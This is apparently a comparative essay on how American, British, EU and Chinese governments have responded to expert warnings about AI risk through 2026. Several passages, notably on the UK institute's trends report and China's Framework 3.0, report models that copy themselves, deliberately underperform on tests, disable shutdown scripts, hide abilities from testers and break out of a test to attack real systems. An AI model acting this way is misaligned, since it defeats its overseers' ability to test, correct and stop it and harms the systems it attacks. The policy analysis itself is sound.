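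The administration has since added deadlines. Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that at a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to hold the first meetings of their board committees by January 31, 2027. It is too early to know whether the companies will comply, and the accord sets no penalty if they don't.

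### Sanders, Bannon and coalitions across parties

The joint appearance of Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15 was the clearest sign that opinion on AI had not fully split along party lines. Both supported strong restrictions and holding companies to account. According to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, their programmes differed on nearly everything else. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted to slow development, create a national regulator and cut China off from American AI altogether.

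The two men have not produced a joint bill, and a treaty with China would be hard to combine with a technological quarantine of the country. Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence with a Democrat, Greg Casar. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed an open letter asking the government to test and approve AI models, according to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. The administration does test models, but it explicitly rejected compulsory approval in its June order.

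Less famous partnerships got further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI and Trump's endorsement, wrote a broad package of AI laws with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) called their FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal yet. It would have required independent reviews of the largest developers and let the commerce secretary restrict a company that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed that every advanced system have an off switch.

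Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that parts of the Obernolte–Trahan package cleared a House committee in July, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The majority's leaders decide which bills get a floor vote in the House, so a coalition that includes rank-and-file Republicans but not the Speaker can write a detailed bill and still not get one.

### Money, China and the president

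Framing and industry spending are both possible reasons why Republican leaders turned against AI safety experts. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who want regulation. But such money influences both parties. Some Democratic strategists advised their party to go easy on AI to avoid angering donors, the Los Angeles Times noted, citing Politico. Spending probably better explains why Congress passed so little AI legislation than why Republicans in particular came to distrust the experts.

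Trump most often cites competition with China, and he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" in rejecting a slowdown. But the House China Committee's leaders used the same rivalry to argue for more testing, and Bannon used it to argue for a quarantine. Fear of China may be sincere, but it doesn't by itself determine whether a politician welcomes or resents a warning about AI.

The president's position explains more. AI investment supports the stock market and the data centre construction that Trump counts among his achievements. Basu argues that Trump now regards the AI boom as his own and the safety revolt as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Johnson's refusal to schedule a vote fits this, as does the fate of a bill in Utah. The Utah case separates the president's influence from the effect of a party label better than anything in Congress.

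Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, was a Republican in a Republican-controlled legislature. The bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much like California's SB 53, and it passed a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so Republican voters evidently did not punish him for defying the White House.

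The bill might have failed without the letter, and other issues also affected the primary, so this one case can't prove the point. But in both Utah and Washington, Republicans who worked on AI safety in detail often supported it until the White House or party leaders opposed it. The "doomer" label gave those leaders a reason to dismiss the experts, though it was probably not the main reason they opposed the rules.

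### The federal bills of December 2026

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and a month later three serious proposals to regulate advanced AI were under consideration. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

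| Proposal | Main sponsors | How it would control models | Republican backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Maloy, of Utah |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Government approval before release, with testing by independent organisations | None |
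| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Review by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | None formally, though Trahan is still talking to Obernolte |

The strictest of the three bills is the only one with a Republican sponsor, which counts against the view that bipartisan bills must be weak. But it is only a draft, and most of it would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

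The FRONTIER Act lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, as it was revised. The version he and Trahan introduced in July would have overridden many state AI laws, including the main duties in laws like California's. The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte had wanted a single national standard, so this change may be why he is no longer on the bill. The election probably mattered too, because Democrats are about to control both chambers and have less need to compromise with him.

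Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again there, and it will still need some Republican votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat voted in favour, overcoming a filibuster would take four Republican senators. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

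## The United Kingdom and the European Union: expert advice inside the executive

The American bills of December 2026 need Republican votes while a Republican president calls AI doom a hoax. British ministers rarely face this obstacle. The prime minister normally leads the party that controls the House of Commons, so a government that accepts an expert warning can usually legislate on it without opposition votes. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but not block them.

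In the European Union, the Commission proposes nearly all laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend them and vote. The Commission also settles much of the detail after a law passes. The British and EU systems both give an opposing party fewer chances to block expert advice than the American system does, but they also make the advice depend heavily on what ministers or commissioners care about.

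### An institute without a law behind it

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without passing a law. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described the institute as "not a regulator". Under the plan, the institute would test advanced models but would not declare any model safe or take responsibility for its release, and companies would share information voluntarily. A minister, Viscount Camrose, told the House of Lords in May 2024 that the institute reported directly to the technology secretary, who would update Parliament.

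Later prime ministers could therefore rearrange it easily. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the institute's parent department, which was just over three years old, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brought the institute's experts closer to the prime minister, but a future prime minister could probably close it just as easily.

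Parliament has less influence over the institute. In a letter published by UK Parliament in September 2026, the chair of a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away.

### What changed with the name

When Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, he said its work would stay the same. Its founding plan and later publications support that claim on most subjects, with one clear exception.

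| Subject | Plan in November 2023 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Included, with closer ties to defence and intelligence bodies |
| Crime | Cyber-crime | Also fraud and child sexual abuse, through a new team working with the Home Office |
| Loss of human control | Included | Included |
| Persuasion and psychological effects | Included | Included |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | No longer a focus |
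| Power to compel companies | None | None |

The 2023 plan included biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's early priorities, and suggested building tools to find bias in training data. Kyle told Parliament that other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias instead, but Burnham has since abolished that department. The plan listed only what the institute would "likely" test, so it is unclear how much research on bias stopped.

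The AI Security Institute continued to work on loss of control, although the word "security" does not naturally describe that work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covered tests of whether models can copy themselves, an ability they would need to escape human control. Models' success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could also deliberately do badly on tests when told to, though the institute had no evidence that they copied themselves or underperformed spontaneously.

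The same publication found that over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also found that the factors that make models more persuasive tend to make them less accurate, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had joined the institute to lead research on AI's social effects, stayed on as a research director after the renaming.

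Critics saw a turn towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* pointed to a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The AI Security Institute's interim director also came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But the AI Security Institute's publications don't suggest that defence work displaced its other work, and the 2023 plan had already included both safety and security.

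The institute grew from 23 technical researchers in early 2024 to more than 100 after the renaming. Its budget is harder to compare because the £100 million that the Conservatives announced for the taskforce that became the institute (UKAuthority, *UK Government plans to set up AI Safety Institute*) was not an annual figure. Under Labour, DSIT gave the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million for each following year until 2029–30, a cut of 9% before inflation (DSIT, 2025). In November 2026 Labour added £500 million, but the institute will get only part of it because the money also covers cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

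The order of events is more useful than the budget for judging the new name's effect. Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the institute under its old name for seven months, so the word "security" can't explain why the institute survived the change of party. The new name may have helped later, for example in dealing with an American administration that disliked talk of AI safety.

### The British law that never came

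Both main parties, while in office, have promised to regulate AI and then put it off. In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had a Conservative chair, asked the Conservative government for a short AI bill (*Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions*). The government left the bill out of its legislative programme that November.

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, argued that an international agreement on testing was faster than legislation. She said a law would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months. The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* reports that Labour's Matt Rodda criticised the delay.

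Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The party then won 411 of the 650 Commons seats. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year. The planned bill would have made companies' voluntary promises to submit their models for government testing legally binding, but the government never introduced it.

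No opposing party could have blocked that bill in the Commons, so ministers themselves must have held it back. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, describes a Guardian report in which anonymous Labour sources said ministers had delayed it to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, suspected the same. This doesn't prove the motive, and ministers also wanted AI investment. But if the sources are right, American party politics affected a British decision even though the British parties were not similarly divided.

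In 2026 two parliamentary committees renewed the demand for an AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from several parties and both houses, reported on September 14 that British law puts most of the responsibility on those who use AI and little on those who build it. Regulators can't test a model before release or stop a dangerous one. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee called for a single AI regulator and stricter duties for riskier systems.

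The committee also wanted to prohibit some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems, and to leave the details to public consultation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was less worried. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. In its reply on November 20, the government stressed the role of existing regulators.

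The Commons business committee reached a similar conclusion on economic grounds. It calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that firms would adopt AI more readily if they had confidence in the safeguards. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found, including the lack of a duty to report near misses. The committee wanted a new regulator that could pause dangerous training. The AI Security Institute would remain separate and supply technical evidence, while ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept.

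One committee framed AI risk as a threat to human rights and the other as an obstacle to growth, and neither has yet obtained a bill. This is only one pair of reports, but it suggests that a better frame would not have been enough to get one. British committees can question and embarrass ministers but can't make them legislate.

Individual members of Parliament have even less power to do so. Alex Sobel, the Labour chair of the human rights committee, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill was unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

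### Burnham puts an international agreement first

On November 30, 2026, Burnham gave the strongest endorsement of expert warnings about AI by a British prime minister so far. He told the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that the AI Security Institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was not certain. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI able to build better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He had also asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks.

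Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four aims: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from criminals.

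When the committee asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the 2027 summit. The institute's advice had led to an endorsement, a new Cabinet body and more money, but no binding law.

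The speed of this change shows how heavily advice inside the executive depends on one person's attention. Burnham admitted that he at first needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report. Four months into the job, he had made AI a main theme of British foreign policy.

The government defends waiting by arguing that Britain doesn't control the companies that matter. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said on December 6 that people were wrong to think Britain could make the risks go away by passing a law. He added, according to LBC's *UK 'cannot put the brakes on AI' using domestic legislation*, that the most advanced development happens in the United States, with China some way behind.

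Access to models gives ministers another reason for caution. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, said the government wanted to stay aligned with Washington partly because the institute has special access to American models. That access depends on goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A law could make testing compulsory for any company selling in Britain, but a company might then keep its best models out of the country.

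The weakness of Burnham's plan is that it needs American agreement. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for compulsory testing of the most advanced models before release, but Britain had not signed it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Donelan had also preferred an international agreement to a British law, and three years later Britain had no such law.

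Ministers have one advantage over an American president, because a government with a large majority can credibly threaten to legislate. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the government had threatened AI companies with legislation if they weren't open about new models. Such a threat becomes less believable each year that no bill appears.

### The EU's scientific panel

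The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the kind of law that Britain has postponed. It also gives independent scientists a formal way to issue warnings. Under Article 68, the Commission selects the members of a scientific panel for their expertise in AI. Members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, publish a declaration of their interests, and take instructions from no one. Commission rules adopted in March 2025 allow up to 60 members.

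The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90 it can also send the office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. It can do so on either of two grounds:

- it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level;
- it suspects that the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

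After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, restrict its sale, all without a parliamentary vote. But the Act does not require it to take any of these steps, so the commissioners can also do nothing. The panel's independence protects what its members say, but the politicians who appointed them decide whether to act.

### A dispute over which risks to list

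Scientists had more direct influence over the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, wrote it between late 2024 and July 2025. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report.

The most politically revealing argument was over which systemic risks every company should have to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider.

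The Act's definition of systemic risk supported both sides. It covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and the Idaho and Illinois debates showed that much weaker software can also discriminate. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against making it optional to address such risks. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process because it thought the drafts did too little to protect access to reliable information.

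Companies complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, mainly over copyright and outside testing. Civil society groups objected that the companies had their own workshops with the chairs. It is hard to tell whether company pressure or the chairs' own judgement moved discrimination off the main list.

The final code was a compromise. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion in deciding which ones they identify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

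Britain's institute had stopped focusing on bias only a month before the third draft. Britain used the term "security" and the EU used "systemic risk", but both ended up concentrating on nearly the same dangers. This may owe more to a shared community of experts, including Bengio, who advised in both places, than to either term. Pressure from the new American administration is another possible cause, since both decisions came soon after it took office.

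### Voters, parties and the reasons for continuity

There is very little evidence on whether AI risk divides British or European voters by party. No series of European polls comparable to the American ones tracks the same question by party over several years. Trust in the expert bodies is even less well documented. Kyle wrote that renaming the institute matched what the public expected of it, but he cited no survey.

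The closest measure of public trust in Europe's approach is a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries from spring 2025. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The figures are weak evidence of public trust in the EU's experts, because people may trust the EU as a regulator without having heard of its scientific panel.

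The Conservatives founded the institute and Labour kept it. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, planned to call for a treaty to pause work on superintelligence. Robert Jenrick of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, said in December that his party was "very worried" about AI, and stressed the disruption it could bring to working people. Reynolds, from the governing party, was among the more sceptical, calling some warnings "fairly hyperbolic". British voters who take cues from parties therefore have little reason to associate concern about AI with one side.

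This weak division between the parties is probably the main reason the institute survived the change of government. Labour had criticised the Conservatives for doing too little about AI, so it had no reason to abolish their institute. Executive control made the institute as easy to close as to keep, and the new name came too late to have contributed to its survival.

The EU's arrangements have firmer legal protection. A new Commission could ignore the panel's alerts, but it could not abolish the panel unless the European Parliament and the member states changed the law. Britain's institute has no such protection, and it has not yet had to work under a government that rejects its warnings.

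## China: expert warnings inside a one-party state

Chinese experts on AI risk don't have to win over an opposition party or worry that an election will change the government, because the Communist Party has governed without a rival since 1949. If party competition stops governments from acting on expert warnings, Chinese leaders should act on them more readily than American leaders. Chinese officials now use some of the same language as scientists who warn about losing control of AI. It is hard to tell whether the scientists persuaded them, because most advice is private and officials rarely announce what they have rejected.

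### How advice reaches Chinese leaders

Most Chinese think tanks belong to the state in some way. *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes* traces their structure to the Soviet model, in which each institute does research and planning for a ministry or party body. The institutes' scholars advise mainly through written reports and private consultations, and they depend on the patronage of senior officials. A leader who likes an internal report can write an instruction on it that prompts ministries to act.

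A few experts also lecture to the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, at its study sessions. The April 2025 session was about AI. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The official account reports Xi's remarks at length but not the lecture, so outsiders can't compare Zheng's advice with what Xi took from it.

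Experts deal mostly with ministries on AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, as the lead agency and the science ministry as another important one. Several think tanks and scholars contributed ideas to their rules, notably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and an institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, calls the route from such advisers to regulation a "policy funnel". He also says Chinese regulators are willing to adapt ideas from abroad, even from rivals.

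Zhu Xufeng, a scholar of public policy, distinguishes semi-official think tanks, which have a place in the state's hierarchy, from non-governmental ones. According to a summary of Zhu's research by On Think Tanks, administrative links mattered more for semi-official think tanks than the amount of expertise in their region. The semi-official ones work chiefly as advisers, while non-governmental think tanks have to promote their research in public and rely more on personal networks to reach officials.

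Rank also matters, and a think tank usually ranks one level below the body that supervises it. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, so it has better access than a provincial academy. Officials who move to a think tank tend to lose contacts along with their old powers, so a past career in government helps less than it might seem to. Zhu's result doesn't show that officials ignore good analysis, because the expertise available in a region is only a rough measure of the quality of a think tank's work.

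In *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, Mokry (2025) traced ideas from expert debates into official statements and found that experts' influence also depends on whether leaders want advice. Scholars on government advisory committees could influence policy even when the leadership showed little interest in hearing from academics. Institutes in Shanghai and Guangdong that answered only to local governments had influence when Beijing was asking think tanks for help, as it did in a 2015 guideline. ECFR, a European think tank, describes that guideline as a plan for a new kind of Chinese think tank with highly expert staff.

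A government's interest in expert advice can disappear without an election. After a speech by Xi in 2016, the Party tightened its control of universities, and investigations and dismissals of scholars rose sharply from 2017. Calls for research proposals used more of the Party's concepts, and Mokry concludes that the most prestigious grants came to require close alignment with official ideology.

Mokry studied foreign policy, but both conditions seem to favour AI experts now. Many of the best-known experts work at Tsinghua University, which is close to the state, and the leadership has signalled that it wants help. In July 2024, for example, a major Party document called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

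### Warnings in the Party's language

Three of the Chinese experts who have warned most openly about AI are at Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu; and the policy scholar Xue Lan. In May 2024 all three co-wrote a paper in *Science* with Hinton and Bengio, warning of an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

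That July, Yao and Zhang publicly urged China to set up its own AI safety institute and join the network that other countries were forming, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* They were asking for more than their government had agreed to, since Chinese representatives had attended the Seoul AI summit two months earlier but had not signed the joint statement about that network.

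Officials usually describe the danger in milder terms, saying that China must balance development and security and that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" covers both a scientist's fear of a rogue machine and an official's fear of a chatbot that criticises the Party. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials never had to choose between them, as Britain did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

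Experts often adopt these phrases. Lin and Chen's *From digital to embodied intelligence* reports that the AI scientist Gong Ke, speaking to the state-run Global Times, explained China's approach through the four questions about AI that Xi had posed in a July 2026 speech. An expert who talks like this may agree with every word, or may have found that it is the safest way to be heard.

Officials also borrow Xi's wording in government documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2026 opens with a sentence that matches one from Xi's July speech word for word. So when an expert's article and a later regulation share a phrase, both may have taken it from Xi.

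### What survived from one expert statement

A passage that experts wrote before the government did is a better test. In March 2024, Yao and Zhang joined Bengio and other Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in signing a statement that proposed "red lines" for AI. Six months later, a standards committee under the internet regulator's guidance published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes it as China's first AI safety framework with an explicit scenario of future loss of control.

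| Danger | Scientists' statement, March 2024 | Official framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying | No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Future AI might copy itself |
| Power-seeking | No AI system should act to increase its own power unduly | Future AI might seek external power and compete with humans for control |

The framework included both dangers but left out the scientists' rules about what no system should do. Officials wrote instead that certain behaviour could not be ruled out. The scientists' concern about AI improving itself was missing from the 2024 scenario but appeared in the 2026 version.

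The overlap doesn't prove that this statement influenced the framework. Self-copying and power-seeking were common themes in international research by 2024, so the drafters could have found them elsewhere.

Chinese experts helped to establish the term "agile governance", which means that regulators should adjust their methods as the technology changes. The science ministry's committee on AI governance, chaired by Xue Lan, included it among eight principles published in 2019, and it is still among the principles of the 2026 framework. The idea is easy for officials to accept because it leaves them free to decide what to do.

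### From a future possibility to a present concern

Between 2024 and 2026, Chinese official statements on loss of control became more specific and more urgent.

| Date | Document or event | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework | AI might one day compete with humans for control |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Xi called for risk warning and emergency response systems |
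| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | AI's intelligence might leap suddenly, and preventing loss of control became a principle |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement |

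The newest framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calls for vigilance in case AI develops faster than people can predict or control. It describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of a test to attack real systems. It doesn't name any companies, but the attack resembles the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face two months earlier. Chinese officials thus put a foreign incident into national guidance quickly, which supports Sheehan's point about learning from abroad.

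The framework also calls for prompt action on risks to "human survival and development". The Straits Times reports that in 2025 an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website used nearly the same words to explain the new principle on loss of control. The 2026 principles do not include the commentary's more vivid phrase about AI "breaking loose". The commentator was explaining a policy that officials had already adopted, so the shared wording may have come from the officials rather than the expert.

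The framework is guidance, not law. According to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with research institutes, companies and two bodies linked to the internet regulator. Its principles give security and development equal weight but also call promoting innovation the "first priority". The framework lists American export controls among the risks, as a threat to China's supply of chips and software.

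China has binding rules for particular uses of AI, such as public chatbots, but no general AI law. The Carnegie Endowment wrote about a possible national law in 2023. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into AI legislation. On November 3 the economic planning agency said the country would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. China has no opposition party to block a bill, so the delay must come from inside the government, as it did in Britain.

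AI agents may get binding rules sooner. China has begun drafting a compulsory national safety standard for them, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the world's first such standard.

### The safety institute that Yao and Zhang asked for

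China presented an AI safety institute seven months after Yao and Zhang called for one. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and organisers listed it as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* Its website was only in English, and the association described its role as representing China in dialogue with institutes abroad.

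The association's Chinese name is closer to "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development before safety. "Network" is also the more accurate word, because the association is a loose grouping with no secretariat or executive body, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Tsinghua provides its address, telephone number and many of its leading staff. Its members include CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both test AI systems. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified most of the members as doing similar work to the British and American institutes, so the association mainly brought existing bodies together.

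Geopolitechs suspects that the government had not decided on its approach, or that the research institutions had not agreed on a leader. AI Frontiers sees the coalition as politically pragmatic. These explanations are compatible, because a network lets several well-connected institutions take part without making officials choose between them. Zhu's research on administrative ties would lead us to expect this arrangement.

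Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the association's emergence pivotal for the governance of advanced AI in China. As the title suggests, experts did much of the work of building it. The association said it had the government's backing, but soon after the launch Concordia AI reported in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it had found no public endorsement by officials and could not tell what powers the association had within China. By then Britain's institute had a budget and its own technical staff. Yao and Zhang seem to have obtained a Chinese representative in international discussions more than a national testing body.

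### The Qiushi essay

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

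According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay goes further than the 2024 framework, which placed loss of control in the future. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), so the editors apparently stood by it.

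A sceptic could answer that the essay expresses the journal's view and does not change policy. It contains no call to slow down. The translation is also disputable, because some Chinese readers understand the term translated as "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

The rest of the essay gives sceptics more support. The warning is one sentence in a long paragraph on dangers that cross borders, such as deepfakes and attacks on power grids. That paragraph concludes that no country can manage such risks alone, and the essay then recommends the United Nations and a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. The essay also criticises "individual countries", a common way of referring to the United States, for export controls and exclusive clubs.

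Qing Yuan recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A writer who wanted urgent action on a threat to human survival would probably not start there. The essay does call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, but in a sentence almost identical to one in the framework published two months earlier.

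The essay is therefore good evidence that a writer can now discuss extinction in *Qiushi*, the Party's own journal, but only weak evidence that the leadership has made the risk a priority. Being able to discuss it still matters to Chinese experts, because a scientist raising the subject in a report to a ministry can now quote *Qiushi*.

### Whether one-party rule makes advice easier to adopt

The case that one-party rule helps expert warnings get adopted rests mainly on speed and continuity. China revised its AI framework twice in two years, and no new governing party took power and cancelled it. Chinese experts also aren't accused of helping a rival party, an accusation that badly damaged RAND in Washington.

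But outsiders learn about most of the expert proposals that the government adopts and few of those it rejects. Suppose that governments in two countries each adopt 10 of every 100 expert proposals and announce all 10. In one country, lawmakers and journalists make 90% of the rejected proposals public, so observers see 10 adopted and 81 rejected, an adoption rate of about 11%. In the other, only 5% of the rejected proposals become known, so observers see 10 adopted and four or five rejected, a rate of about 69%. In this invented example, secrecy alone makes one government look about six times as receptive as the other.

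Failed American bills are easy to find because their text stays public, whereas a Chinese internal report that no official acts on usually leaves no public trace. Yao and Zhang made their proposal in public, which is the only reason outsiders know that the safety institute fell short of what similar bodies have elsewhere.

Experts may also fit their advice to what leaders want. If scholars expect officials to welcome warnings about control but not calls to slow down, many will leave out the calls to slow down. The adoption rate would then be high because experts had already dropped the advice officials were likely to reject. Mokry's evidence on research grants makes this plausible, although it comes from a different field. Because experts may tailor their advice this way, similar wording in expert and official texts is weak evidence that experts influenced policy, unless the experts said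 it first and it went against the official line at the time.

Official warnings may serve diplomacy too. On September 14, 2026, the day that Trump called AI doom a hoax, China released Framework 3.0, which raises concern about AI that improves itself. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily said the same day that the appeals of Amodei, Altman and Musk for slower development were a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". A day later, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), Guo mentioned the American remarks again, but this time he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and cited the new framework.

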